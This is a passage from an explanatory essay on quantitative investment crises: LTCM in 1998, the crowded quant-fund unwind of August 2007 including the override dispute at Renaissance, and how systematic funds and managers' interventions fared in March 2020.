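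| Swap spread | LTCM's position | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gained if it narrowed | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | Gained if it narrowed | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| France | Gained if it widened | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Japan | Neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |

The pattern fits his explanation, although it is weaker in relative terms, since the French spread rose by 35% and the American spread by 56%. Option prices fit it too. LTCM had sold options on the main American and European indices, where the volatility implied by option prices rose by between 7.1 and 9.5 percentage points. Implied volatility rose by only 4.7 points on Japan's Nikkei 225, on which LTCM had not sold options.

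This is probably the best evidence for any of the explanations, but the prices came from JWM Partners, the firm LTCM's partners founded afterwards, and the test covers only a few markets. MacKenzie acknowledges that the test also can't separate sales by imitators from the later run on LTCM itself, which would have affected the same prices.

The last explanation is poor human judgment, and the main evidence is the 1997 payout of $2.7 billion. Dunbar puts LTCM's losses by the time of the rescue at $4.5 billion. If the fund had kept the $2.7 billion and held the same positions, it would have had about $3 billion left after those losses, and its lenders might never have panicked. But the partners insisted on being fully invested, so they might have used the extra money to take larger positions. They also thought that trading in many countries made the fund diversified, when most of its trades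 were bets that price gaps would narrow.

LTCM's expansion into unfamiliar trades did less damage than critics often suggest. About two-thirds of its losses came from index options, which were a fairly new business for the fund, and swap spreads, which had always been central to it. MacKenzie found hardly anyone who could be shown to have called the fund wildly risky before the crisis. One adviser did withdraw $10 million of clients' money after hearing about a merger bet, though he later called the withdrawal "dumb luck".

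### The banks' profit

The banks profited from the rescue. By 30 June 1999 the fund had returned 14.1% since their investment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long-Term Capital to Repay Banks, Investors*. Only 4.1% of that came in 1999, so the fund must have earned nearly 10% in the last months of 1998. The banks had recovered all their money by the end of 1999. This supports the partners' claim that their positions were worth more than they could be sold for in September 1998, at least to an owner with fresh capital who was in no hurry to sell.

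The rescue itself helped prices recover, because traders stopped expecting a fire sale, so the recovery doesn't show that LTCM could have held on alone. Rosenfeld said that the options LTCM had sold returned to more normal prices once it was clear that the new owners would not dump everything. Several of those owners were also the lenders that had been demanding collateral. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates that autumn, including an emergency cut on 15 October. The Los Angeles Times' *Long-Term Capital Turning a Profit* linked the fund's first gains under its new owners to those cuts and to the recovery of the bond market. Without the rescue, LTCM would have had to survive until then with roughly $400 million and a broker about to cut it off.

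A return of 14.1% on about $4 billion is some $560 million, only an eighth of what the fund had lost. The profit was small partly because the banks were selling positions as well as holding them. CNN Money (1999) quoted their spokesman on a "significant risk reduction program". Rosenfeld claimed that Buffett would have doubled his money in a year by leaving the positions alone, but this is hypothetical because the deal never happened. Many price gaps were still unusually wide more than a year after the crisis.

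After LTCM, Meriwether and several of his partners made similar trades at JWM Partners, but with less borrowing and a procedure for liquidating the portfolio if losses grew too large. The firm followed that procedure in the 2008 financial crisis. It had lost 40% by the end, but Rosenfeld told Reeder that it managed to sell everything and return what was left to investors.

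## August 2007 and cutting positions while others cut

LTCM's positions in 1998 were too large for the market to absorb. The quantitative equity funds of August 2007 mostly held ordinary listed shares, which are much easier to sell, and many of the funds cut their positions. They ran into difficulty because they held similar shares and sold them within the same few days.

The trouble began in American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Two Bear Stearns credit funds collapsed in June 2007, and a third fund, Sowood, lost more than half its value in July. Funds that traded shares by computer had little to do with mortgages, but according to press reports that Khandani and Lo collected, a Highbridge Capital Management fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and the largest fund at Tykhe Capital, another quantitative firm, had lost about 20%.

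### A simulated fund

Khandani and Lo measured the crisis with the contrarian strategy described earlier, which buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners. Its holding in share *i* on day *t* is

wᵢ,ₜ = −(Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − Rₘ,ₜ₋₁) / N

Here Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ,ₜ₋₁ is the average return of all the shares on that day, and N is the number of shares, about 3,700 in 2007. The holdings add up to zero, so the strategy is market-neutral.

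The strategy buys what other investors are eager to sell and profits if the price then recovers. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as they do when a large investor sells the same shares for days. Khandani and Lo could therefore use its losses to detect a mass liquidation. They left out trading costs, which would be high for a portfolio of thousands of stocks that changes every day, because they were using the strategy as a gauge, not estimating what a real fund could have earned.

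Khandani and Lo had no data on the funds' leverage, so they inferred it from the strategy's falling profits. With leverage of 2:1, the strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.15% in 2006. Matching the 1998 return in 2006 would have required positions almost four times as large, or leverage of about 7.8:1, which they rounded to 8:1. The same calculation for 2007 gives almost 9:1, but nobody could have known that year's average return at the start of the year. The method assumes that managers borrow more to keep returns at the level investors expect. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, though some funds surely borrowed less. A second Highbridge fund was down only 5.2% by 8 August.

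At 8:1 leverage, the simulated strategy lost 4.64% on Tuesday 7 August, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday. The S&P 500 rose over Tuesday and Wednesday and fell by about 3% on Thursday, so a general fall in share prices can't explain the first two losses.

David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said that his firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the usual bell curve, even one such day should never happen. Khandani and Lo thought Viniar's statement was a poor defence of the strategies, since the sensible conclusion is that the funds had underestimated their normal risk. They suggested this could happen because contrarian trading dampens price swings, and managers may treat the resulting calm as a reason to borrow more. Past volatility then doesn't indicate what will happen when many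 of these traders exit at the same time.

### The unwind hypothesis

Under Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis, a large fund or bank trading desk with several kinds of investment had probably lost money on credit and needed cash or wanted less risk. Its shares were easier to sell than its credit investments, so it closed a large market-neutral share portfolio in a hurry. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Firms take several days after the end of a month to value their holdings, so managers may have first faced their July losses around 7 August.

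Closing that portfolio pushed down the shares that quant funds tended to own and pushed up the ones they had sold short. Funds with similar positions lost money on Tuesday and Wednesday, and most of them probably cut their own positions before trading opened on Thursday. Khandani and Lo call this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous" because the cuts caused Thursday's losses. By Friday, either the selling had ended or new buyers had noticed how far prices had moved.

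Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this account. If investors had learned something bad about the companies the funds owned, the prices should have stayed low. The losses were also worst among medium-sized companies, as the hypothesis predicts, because contrarian trading earns little on the largest companies and big funds can't trade the smallest ones in volume. For one group of medium-sized companies, the three daily losses totaled 9.33% before the extra leverage, compared with 6.85% for all shares. The same strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, while LTCM was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms then traded both bonds and shares, and that the share funds were smaller and borrowed less.

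In a follow-up published in 2008, Khandani and Lo examined share prices at five-minute intervals and simulated portfolios based on five common ways of picking shares. They concluded that the selling had started earlier than they first thought. Portfolios that favoured cheap shares had been declining since July, and concentrated selling seems to have lasted from the market's opening on Monday 6 August until about 1 p.m. From 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell seem to have withdrawn some of their money, so a fund that cut its positions on Thursday 9 August would probably have moved prices more than one that made the same cut a week earlier.

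All of this evidence is indirect. Funds report voluntarily to the hedge-fund database that Khandani and Lo used to estimate the industry's growth, and it omits many of the funds that made headlines. Khandani and Lo also couldn't tell whether sales were forced or voluntary, even the first ones. They describe an alternative in which several quant managers saw the trouble in credit markets and decided in early August to borrow less as a precaution, without realising how many others held the same shares. If that is what happened, the crisis probably began with overrides.

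They also changed their minds about how much the people involved had known. In 2007 they wrote that some professionals already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even those directly involved may not have seen the wider picture. On the evening of 7 August, a manager could see their own fund's losses but could not tell how many other funds were selling.

### How modest cuts injure everyone

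Crowding means that many funds hold similar positions, so one fund's selling causes losses for the others. It can happen without funds copying each other's formulas. Quant managers tested their ideas on the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as a tendency for cheap shares to do better than expensive ones. Many also bought their risk models from the same few suppliers.

*Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) reported that Renaissance Technologies and AQR Capital Management shared four of their ten largest shareholdings in June 2007: Johnson & Johnson, Lockheed Martin, IBM and Chevron. This is weaker evidence of crowding than it looks, because many funds would own these large companies anyway.

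Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to separate crowding from the quality of a strategy. Suppose that several large funds buy the American shares with odd-numbered identification codes and sell short those with even-numbered ones. The strategy is worthless, but if one fund closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money, and they lose more if the positions are larger or are closed faster. The same would happen to funds that shared a good strategy. A loss caused by crowding is therefore no evidence that the model's forecasts were wrong, although it shows that the model underestimated the risk.

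In *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, Kane and Enos (2008) described the week as managers of a quantitative share portfolio. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of only 0.23% from January 2005 to 7 August 2007, but it lost 4% on 8 August and another 4% on 9 August. They argued that a 10% cut is modest and sensible for any one fund in a volatile market, but that "every quant is crushed" when all funds make the same cut.

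Suppose that 50 funds each hold the same positions as the fund in the earlier example, with $100 million of capital and $800 million of gross exposure. If each cuts its positions by a tenth, it makes $80 million of trades, and together the funds make $4 billion of trades in the same direction. Suppose that this pushes the longs down by 1% and the shorts up by 1% before the typical fund has finished trading. Each fund then loses $8 million, or 8% of its capital. Its gross exposure falls to $720 million and its capital to $92 million, so its leverage falls only from 8:1 to 7.8:1 and it is hardly any safer.

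Under the trading-cost formula described earlier, a fund that made the same cut alone would have moved prices by about 0.14%, and the cut would have cost it about $1.1 million instead of $8 million. The other 49 funds' trades account for the difference.

If the combined trades move prices by 1.25%, the cut leaves leverage unchanged. If they move prices by 2%, each fund's leverage rises to about 8.6:1, and funds with a limit of 8:1 all have to cut again.

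The losses also spread to strategies that had seemed unrelated. Kane and Enos compared their portfolio with a rough simulation of a strategy that bets on reversals over three days. The correlation was 18% from January to July and 84% in the first half of August. The August figure covers only 11 trading days and is dominated by four extreme ones, so its exact size means little. But a firm that ran both kinds of strategy to spread its risk would have lost money on both at the same time.

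Discretionary managers helped end the losses. According to Kane and Enos, they had stood aside while seemingly random shares soared or plunged without news. Press reports then linked the moves to quant funds, and after two days the prices were too attractive to ignore. Some quant managers also saw the opportunity and bought.

### The cost of leaving late

The table below uses the simulated returns to estimate how much a fund would have gained or lost by leaving at each point. It compounds the four daily returns for a fund that keeps its leverage at 8:1 while invested. The estimates exclude trading costs and assume that a fund that leaves stays out until Friday's close.

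| Decision | Result for 7–10 August |
|---|---|
| Hold throughout | −7.4% |
| Leave after 7 August | −4.6% |
| Leave after 8 August | −15.4% |
| Leave after 9 August | −25.1% |
| Halve leverage after 8 August | −10.8% |

Holding throughout, for example, gives 0.9536 × 0.8867 × 0.8857 × 1.2367 = 0.926, a loss of 7.4%. Leaving after the first bad day beats holding, but leaving after the second or third is much worse than holding, even though the manager has more evidence by then that something is wrong. Halving leverage after 8 August avoids half of Thursday's loss but gives up half of Friday's gain, so the result lies between leaving that evening and holding.

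Trading costs could erase the gain from even the early exit. Exiting early saves about $2.7 million for a fund that started with $100 million, but the fund has to close about $763 million of positions. If the trades cost more than about 0.36% of their value, the saving disappears. A fund that tried to sell everything overnight, in shares that others were also selling, could easily have paid that much.

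The late exits did so badly mainly because the fund missed Friday's gains. A fund that left on Wednesday evening and returned on Thursday evening would have gained 4.6% over the four days. Nobody could have planned that, but it shows that a manager who cuts positions also has to decide when to restore them.

Khandani and Lo give a smaller loss of 1.72% for the week for a fund that kept its positions. That figure is the sum of the daily returns, not the compounded return, and it includes Monday 6 August, when the strategy gained about 2%. Without Monday, the sum is −3.73%. They report in a note that compounding all five days gives −5.52%.

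The choice of method matters because the two calculations describe funds that behave differently. Compounding describes a fund that adjusts its positions to its capital every day, so after losses it has smaller positions when the rebound comes. Adding describes a fund that keeps the same dollar positions throughout, which requires lenders who will let its leverage rise. If such a fund starts with $100 million of capital and $800 million of gross exposure, by Thursday evening its capital is down to $72.6 million and its leverage is 11:1. If its broker insists on 8:1, the fund must raise $27.4 million or close about $219 million of positions just before the rebound.

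Daily prices make this problem more urgent. Khandani and Lo point out that a lender entitled to withdraw credit after a 20% fall can do so the first time the portfolio falls that far, even if prices recover immediately. The simulated fund would have fallen that far on Thursday. But Khandani and Lo also think that continuous trading helped investors see what was happening, and that a similar run on rarely traded assets would have caused larger losses and taken longer to reverse.

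### The argument at Renaissance

The best-known override of that week was at Renaissance, Jim Simons's firm. Its Medallion fund traded rapidly in many markets and managed money almost entirely for the firm's own staff. The Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund managed outside investors' money and held shares for months or longer. Burton's *Renaissance Technologies Hedge Fund Declines 8.7% in August* reported on 10 August that the institutional fund had $29 billion and had lost 8.7% so far that month.

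Peter Brown, who ran the firm's trading with Robert Mercer, gave his account in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023). He was returning from holiday when the losses began and went straight from the airport to the office, where he found Simons, Mercer and Paul Broder, the head of risk control, studying the screens. Simons was frightened and wanted to cut positions heavily. Broder also wanted to cut, and Mercer didn't object.

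Brown disagreed. The model was producing larger predictions than he had ever seen, and he thought this was because other funds were dumping similar positions and driving prices to absurd levels. He argued that prices had to recover, so Renaissance should keep its positions or even add to them. He was outvoted three to one, but he persuaded the others to cut more slowly. Prices then recovered, and the firm made a great deal of money on the positions it still had.

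Wall Street Journal reporter Greg Zuckerman gave another account in his 2019 book about Simons, for which he interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and spoke to Simons for over ten hours. According to Jewish Insider's summary, *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager*, Simons feared that the firm might not survive many more losses and decided to sell shares until the market stabilised. After the recovery, some people complained that the gains would have been larger if he had not overridden the trading system. Simons replied, "I'd make the same decision again."

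The accounts differ on how much support Simons had. Zuckerman told Ritholtz (2019), in a podcast interview, that Simons "overruled his colleagues", whereas Brown recalled being outvoted. Both may be right, because Simons could have had a majority among the four men in the room while researchers elsewhere in the firm opposed him. Both accounts are retrospective. Brown was speaking 16 years later, about an argument in which he had turned out to be largely right, and his interviewer ran the part of Goldman Sachs that serves quantitative firms.

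They agree that the cut was a human decision, and neither mentions a rule or a lender that required it, so it was an override. But Renaissance may have been closer to a forced sale than this suggests. Brown said he learned to keep enough in reserve "to just hang on", which implies that the firm's reserves in August 2007 were uncomfortably small. The firm had larger reserves by the autumn of 2008.

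Simons and Brown don't seem to have disagreed much about the cause of the losses. On 9 August, before the rebound, Simons wrote to investors that the firm appeared to have been caught in a wave of deleveraging by quant funds. According to Zuckerman, he also accepted that Renaissance would probably make money if it kept to its models, but he worried that it might not. Suppose that on Thursday evening a manager expects Friday to bring either another loss like Thursday's or the rebound that actually came. Based on the simulated returns, holding positions would make money on average if the rebound had at least a one-in-three chance. But the average is a poor guide for an owner who could lose the whole firm if the losses continue, and Simons owned at least a quarter of Renaissance.

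The size of the model's predictions also couldn't show whether the selling was about to end or had only begun, because in both cases a contrarian model forecasts larger gains the further prices move against it. Brown's confidence also rested on his own judgement of who was selling and why, which was not an output of the model. He had been overconfident before. When the head of risk control worried about the firm's technology shares in 2000, Brown told him that the computer knew what it was doing. Three days of heavy losses followed, and Brown offered to resign.

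Simons had overruled a model's author before. By April 1989 Medallion had lost about 30% from its peak, Teitelbaum reports. James Ax, who ran its trading, had allowed for such a loss in his models and wanted to continue, but Simons wanted to stop and find out what was wrong. Simons prevailed, Ax left, and Ax's successors spent six months rebuilding the system. The fund gained 55.9% the following year, but with a different model, so the gain doesn't show what Ax's models would have earned.

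Medallion gained 3.9% in August 2007, a figure that includes the effect of the cuts. Brown did not give the size or dates of the cuts, so the result without them can't be estimated. The complaints about lost gains are believable, since the staff had their own money in Medallion and prices did recover. But the staff who complained already knew about the recovery, which Simons could not know when he had to decide.

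Shortly before Simons retired, Brown asked him whether he worried that such an aggressive successor might ruin the firm. Simons answered that Brown had been aggressive only because he knew Simons was determined to reduce risk. If so, Brown might have been more cautious had the decision been his alone.

### New capital instead of sales

Other large firms lost heavily without leaving such a detailed account of their decisions. Morgan Stanley's quantitative traders lost $390 million in a single day in early August, according to Teitelbaum. Under Khandani and Lo's hypothesis, a bank desk could have sold first, but they had no evidence identifying one.

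Goldman Sachs and a group of outside investors instead put $3 billion of new capital into the bank's Global Equity Opportunities fund, which had lost more than 30% in a week. This lowered the fund's leverage without requiring it to sell anything. In the example of the fund with fixed positions, $27.4 million of new capital lowers leverage as much as $219 million of trades, and it puts no pressure on prices. Adding capital isn't an override, because the fund can still hold the positions its model specifies.

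New capital is available only to a fund with a rich owner or unusually confident investors, and LTCM had found neither in time. Goldman had its own money to invest and a reputation to protect. Its fund held listed shares, whose prices had already begun to recover on the Friday before the new capital was announced. An investor could reasonably believe the worst was over, which was much harder to believe about LTCM in September 1998.

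### Prudence for one fund and harm to the group

A manager's duty is to the fund's own investors, so harm to other funds is not normally a reason to keep a dangerous position. But in a crowded market, a fund's selling also hurts the fund itself by lowering the value of what it hasn't yet sold. A small fund has much less reason to sell slowly, because its sales hardly affect prices. Renaissance's institutional fund, at $29 billion, was large compared with the little over $160 billion held by all the long/short and market-neutral equity funds in Khandani and Lo's database at the start of 2007. Cutting slowly, as Brown proposed, was probably better for Renaissance as well as for everyone else.

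Based on the simulated returns, a fund that still had its positions on Wednesday evening would have gained about 9.5% by Friday if it kept them. If a fund was sure to survive Thursday, holding was therefore better for its own investors, and it also avoided adding to other funds' losses. Funds that might not survive had good reason to sell, but each sale pushed the next fund closer to its own limit.

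How a fund fared therefore depended heavily on how much it had borrowed before the crisis. With leverage of 4:1, the simulated fund would have been down 13% on Thursday evening instead of 25%, and would have ended Friday down 2.8%. But it would have earned only about half as much as its rivals in calm years, and its investors might have left. Khandani and Lo doubted that funds could solve this by agreeing to borrow less, since each could gain by borrowing more while the others kept to the agreement. They compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

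Kane and Enos expected that managers who remembered August 2007 would be "more eager to be the first one through the exit door" in the next crisis. In the simulated returns, only the earliest exit beat holding, which seems to support that eagerness. But if every manager sells after the first bad day, they will all be selling together again, and selling early will lose as much as selling late did in 2007. Kane and Enos advised having enough capital for such periods, which is close to what Brown says Renaissance learned.

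## March 2020 and a shock outside the models' data

In March 2020, governments closed shops, offices and borders to slow the spread of COVID-19, which changed companies' circumstances. In August 2007, by contrast, the companies whose shares fell had stayed much the same, and prices recovered within days. The models had learned from data that contained no event similar to the 2020 closures. Managers had a new reason to intervene, because some of the models' inputs were no longer true.

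### What stopped working

*The Coronavirus Crisis* (Kaminski and Yang, 2020) puts the S&P 500's loss, including dividends, at 33.8% over the 23 trading days from 19 February to 23 March. Automatic circuit breakers halted all American share trading four times in March, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Says Quant Models Misfired During March Mayhem*. Andrew Lo, who had studied August 2007 with Khandani, told Bloomberg that his preliminary analysis showed a greater dislocation this time.

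Price swings and correlations between assets reached records. Optimisers shrink positions when estimates of risk rise. Bloomberg's *After Quant Bust 2020 Comes a Reckoning for Stock Math Wizzes* (2020) reported that quant funds with hundreds of holdings had to cut them at the same time, which added to the swings.

Company accounts went out of date within weeks. In late March, an airline's latest accounts might still be from the end of 2019, when its planes were full. More frequent data could mislead too. The investment firm Coatue ran a $350 million fund that combined stock picking with computer analysis of data such as website traffic. The Next Web's *This $350M ‘quant fund’ played the stock market using real-time data* (2020), citing Business Insider, reported that the fund's program detected a surge in visits to some retailers' websites, normally a good sign, but did not detect that their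 shops had closed and their revenue was shrinking.

In the corporate bond market, trading became so expensive that many trades were no longer worth making. The Dutch asset manager Robeco needed days or even weeks to rebalance its portfolios, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Quants Get Schooled After Liquidity Storm Upends Trading* (2020). JPMorgan estimated that a typical portfolio of bonds chosen by several signals lost 12% in the first quarter, slightly less than the market's 13%. Without the bonds that investors probably couldn't have traded, the loss was 14%, so the portfolio's apparent advantage depended on those bonds.

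Bloomberg's *Humans Top Bots in Covid Crisis Electronic Bond Trading Test* reported that bond dealers shut off pricing algorithms that were producing wrong prices, and that trades agreed by phone rose to a record on one trading platform. Shutting off the algorithms protected the dealers but left funds with fewer automatic quotes to trade on.

### Why prices did not snap back

The general fall in share prices in March 2020 hurt statistical arbitrage funds, even though they are usually market-neutral and should have been largely unaffected. Kakushadze (2020), a former statistical arbitrage trader, explained why in *Quant Bust 2020*. He argued that shares in the same industry normally move together because long-term investors judge the companies by similar facts. When one share's price moves away from the others, the funds bet that it will return.

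During the crash, long-term investors sold index funds and futures in bulk. That selling affected each share according to its place in an index, regardless of the usual relationships between companies in the same industry. Hedge funds classed as equity market-neutral, which managed only $76 billion at the end of 2019, were far too small to push prices back into line as the American stock market lost roughly $12 trillion in value. Because nearly everything was falling, correlations could rise across the market while breaking down between two similar companies.

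Suppose the shares of two soft-drink makers normally move together, and a fund holds $1 million on each side for every percentage point they drift apart. When a gap of 2 points opens, the fund buys $2 million of the cheaper share and shorts $2 million of the more expensive one. If the gap widens by 2 more points on each of the next three days, the fund loses $40,000, then $80,000, then $120,000, because its position grows each day. It has now lost $240,000 and holds $8 million on each side. If the fund still held this position and the gap closed all at once, it would make $640,000.

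The strategy also lost money in executing its trades. If buyers are bidding $99 for a share and sellers are asking $101, a patient fund tries to buy at $99 and sell short at $101. In a rout, its purchases go through immediately as the price falls past $99, but nobody will pay $101 for the shares it wants to short. To keep its long and short positions equal, it has to short at a much lower price. Some shares also become very expensive or impossible to borrow, and a fund that can't build its short positions is no longer protected against a falling market.

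Kakushadze illustrated his argument with simulated portfolios of the 2,000 most heavily traded American shares over the year to 23 March 2020. Each held $10 million long and $10 million short without borrowing, and would profit if shares returned towards their industry average after moving away from it over the previous 1, 5, 10 or 20 days. Each portfolio opened its positions when the market opened and closed them at the end of the day. No position could exceed 1% of the share's average daily trading volume.

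Between 20 February and 23 March, the one-day versions lost about 10% of the $20 million invested. Most of the versions based on longer periods lost about 15%, and those that grouped companies by a statistical method instead of an official industry list lost even more. A strategy of betting that the previous day's moves would continue made money.

The portfolios didn't borrow or hold shares overnight, so neither borrowing nor overnight holdings can explain the losses. But the simulation doesn't test whether index selling caused them. The strategies had earned almost nothing before the crash, even without trading costs, so few funds would have run them in this form. When Kakushadze did include costs, he assumed roughly the costs of normal times. With leverage of 8:1, a loss of 10% of gross exposure would have wiped out 80% of a fund's capital. Real market-neutral quant funds lost 16.3% in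 the ten months to October, so they must have borrowed less, used better signals or cut their positions. The simulation also ends on the day the market reached its low, so it doesn't show how a fund that kept using the strategies would have done in the recovery.

Kakushadze concluded that statistical arbitrage is "designed to lose money" in such events, much as an insurer loses money in a disaster. He added that anyone able to predict the crash could have earned far more by betting against the whole market. A manager who overrides the model by cutting positions before a crash needs a forecast that the model lacks, and one who waits for losses may sell just before prices recover.

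### What the managers changed

Coatue made the clearest override. In early April it took its quant fund out of the market, reportedly because executives feared that data from the pandemic would confuse the program. The Next Web mentions no rule or lender that required this. The market had already passed its low, and the fund had earned only 2% between its launch in May 2019 and February 2020, so the executives may have had other reasons to stop trading.

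At BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, the systematic credit team combined a rule with what was probably an override. When costs rose, its model automatically required a stronger signal before trading. Fund manager Jeffrey Rosenberg told Bloomberg that the rule drove trading "way, way down", and no one had to step in.

But Rosenberg also reduced the weight of signals based on company fundamentals because the accounts behind them predated the pandemic. Bloomberg presented this as an intervention in the model and mentioned no rule that called for it. The change would count as a routine revision if the team had tested it in the usual way, but the team had little time to do so and no similar period to test it on.

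At Robeco, Patrick Houweling, who manages a quant credit fund, said that staff had some discretion over how to execute trades, when to make them and whether to postpone them. A trader who spreads an order over three days is still carrying out the model's decision, but postponing it indefinitely leaves the fund with a position that differs from the model's output. That is an override if the rules allowed the delay without requiring it. Houweling gave no examples of specific trades, so it is unknown how often this happened.

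APG, which manages Dutch pension money, had a system that let people override its models. Gerben de Zwart, its head of quantitative strategies, told Bloomberg that this helped APG respond faster, which implies that managers did override the models. He gave no dates, positions or returns. Investment Officer later reported that in APG's sustainable share investing, computers rule out about 80% of some 10,000 companies and people decide whether to invest in the rest. Choosing among the remaining companies is ordinary discretionary management rather than an override.

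HSBC's case is harder to classify. By early March, its Multi-Asset Style Factors fund had cut its risk target by 30% after short-term indicators worsened. According to HSBC's factsheet, the fund uses leverage to reach a target volatility of 7% a year. For example, if the portfolio's volatility without leverage is 3.5%, the fund runs it at 2:1. If volatility then doubles, the existing rule lowers leverage to 1:1. Cutting the target by 30%, to 4.9%, lowers leverage further, to 0.7:1.

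Only that last step could be an override, and only if no written rule tied the target to the indicators. HSBC says in its description of the fund that no manager intervenes to "tilt the portfolio away from this systematic approach", which suggests that there was such a rule, but the description may have been written after 2020. It also may not cover a cut that shrinks every position equally, since such a cut arguably doesn't tilt the portfolio.

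### Rules that adapted, for better and worse

Some funds changed their positions quickly without an override. Trend-following funds buy futures on assets that have been rising and sell short those that have been falling, so they end up betting against shares if a crash lasts long enough. Kaminski and Yang, who worked at the quant firm AlphaSimplex, compared two generic trend-following systems over the 23 trading days of the crash. The fast system, which used less than six months of data, gained 7.9%, while the slow one, which used more, lost 2%. The slow system had started with about three times as much in shares as the fast one.

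AlphaSimplex's models could adjust their speed. *Risk.net* reported in *How adaptive models got AlphaSimplex through the Covid crisis* (2020) that the system sped up its moves out of shares and into commodities and bonds. A rule designed by people seems to have produced this change. Kaminski described strong trends in bonds, energy and metals in Bloomberg's *How ‘Crisis Alpha’ Is Being Harvested by Trend-Following Quants* (2020).

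Fast models may have been especially suited to this crash. IASG published a similar comparison in which a fast model gained 6.8% and a medium one lost 5.4%. Graham Capital's *Trend Following* (2020) asked whether such a wide spread reflected skill or luck, and whether the same models would win again in a similar event. Past crises give some reason for doubt. In the first part of the subprime crisis, from October 2007 to March 2008, Kaminski and Yang's slow system gained 19.6%, more than the fast one's 15.4%.

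At Renaissance, automatic adjustment made losses worse. Its institutional equities fund aimed for a beta of no more than 0.4, meaning that it should lose at most 40% as much as the S&P 500. Models estimated the fund's beta and adjusted its market exposure. According to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm's Rotten Run of Results*, the firm told investors in April that its systems had added exposure in early January and cut it later in the quarter. The fund lost 14% in the first quarter, while the S&P 500 lost about 20%. At its target beta, it should have lost no more than about 8%.

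Renaissance said in a September letter that the fund had too little protection in March, and that the models then "overcompensated", leaving it with too much from April to June. From the end of March to the end of the year, the fund lost about another 6% while the S&P 500 gained 47%.

According to the letters, as Bloomberg reported them, Renaissance assigned more people to the problem and had them research ways to improve the beta models and the systems that used them. The letters don't mention anyone overriding the models, as Simons had in 2007. In December, Renaissance argued that results this bad were "not shocking" over such a long record.

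### The override Bridgewater declined

Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund firm, considered overriding its systems but decided against it. Business Insider reported that founder Ray Dalio told clients on 18 March that the firm had no advantage in trading on its views of the virus and that the range of possible outcomes was "so huge". Chief Investment Officer's *Flagship Bridgewater Fund Reportedly Tumbles 20% From Coronavirus* (2020) quoted a separate statement in which he said that "in retrospect we should have cut all risk".

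Dalio's first reason is a good argument against betting on the course of the pandemic. The second, however, supports cutting risk, because the formula for position size described earlier calls for smaller positions when the range of outcomes is wider. Bridgewater could have cut risk without knowing whether markets would rise or fall.

Dalio also wrote that the losses were consistent with what he would have expected in the circumstances. Delevingne of Reuters reported that the version of Pure Alpha targeting 18% annual volatility had lost about 21% by 16 March. A typical swing over two and a half months at that volatility is about 8%, so the loss was more than two and a half times as large. Selling everything at that point might have achieved little, since the flagship fund was down about 20% in mid-March and still down 18.6% in August, according to Fortune's *The losses continue to pile up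 for hedge fund king Ray Dalio* (2020). To make much difference, Bridgewater would have had to act before the crash, when it knew even less about the virus.

Whether Two Sigma overrode its models is unknown. Porzecanski and Parmar (2020), in *Renaissance, Two Sigma drop as quants navigate chaos*, reported results to October that ranged from a 23% loss in one of its macro funds to a 5% gain in its Spectrum fund. They did not say whether anyone had intervened, and the firm declined to comment.

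### Returns after an intervention

The table shows how some of these funds did in 2020. The BlackRock result and both index returns for the full year come from BlackRock's *Certified Shareholder Report of Registered Management Investment Companies* (2021). RCM Alternatives' *How’s Managed Futures Doing during the Corona-Crash* (2020) gives the futures index. Porzecanski and Parmar quoted the hedge fund averages from Aurum Funds.

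| Fund | Response | Return in 2020 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock CoreAlpha Bond | Automatic trading threshold, perhaps with reweighted signals | +8.9%, full year | +7.5%, US bond index |
| HSBC Multi-Asset Style Factors | Lower risk target, by rule or decision | +2%, to spring | None reported |
| AlphaSimplex Managed Futures Strategy | Adaptive rules | Over +7%, to mid-April | −1.5% in February and +0.1% in March, futures funds index |
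| Renaissance Institutional Equities | Automatic hedging | −19%, full year | +18.4%, S&P 500 |
| Bridgewater Pure Alpha II | Declined to override | −18.6%, to August | +1.2%, all hedge funds, to October |
| Two Sigma risk premia | Undisclosed | −11.5%, to October | −8.4%, quant hedge funds |

An override helped only if the fund earned more than it would have with the model left alone. Suppose HSBC's fund cut every position by 30% and kept the cut in place. A 1.4% loss afterwards would have been a 2% loss without the cut, and a 1.4% gain would have been a 2% gain. Leaving trading costs aside, the cut therefore helped only if the portfolio lost money after early March. The reported 2% gain also covers January and February, so it doesn't show whether the portfolio lost money after the cut.

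BlackRock's fund began the year with extra cash and a defensive portfolio, and it was behind its benchmark in April but ahead by December. BlackRock's annual report attributes the fund's performance mainly to its choice of corporate bonds, along with its interest rate positions and low exposure to energy companies. The report doesn't mention reducing the weight of fundamental signals, and Rosenberg didn't say which of his team's funds that change affected.

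Houweling's credit fund beat its benchmark in early 2020, which he attributed to its defensive tilt. Berkien and Houweling (2021) wrote that quant strategies had generally done well in credit but struggled in shares. Both explanations could be true even if human discretion had added nothing.

Managers whose overrides went well have more reason to tell reporters about them, so the published cases may make overrides look more successful than they were.

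### Adjusting the model or waiting for the rebound

Supporters of human adjustment argued that people could see the lockdowns coming before company data reflected them. Joseph Mezrich, a strategist at Nomura Instinet, thought that discretionary managers had beaten quants because they adapted faster. His evidence was that their portfolios had moved further from their benchmarks, which shows that they made larger changes but not that these changes were why they did better. In *Three Quant Lessons from COVID-19*, the former AQR researcher de Prado doubted that any one algorithm could work in all conditions. But he favoured better algorithms over manual control, and he had his own machine-learning methods to promote.

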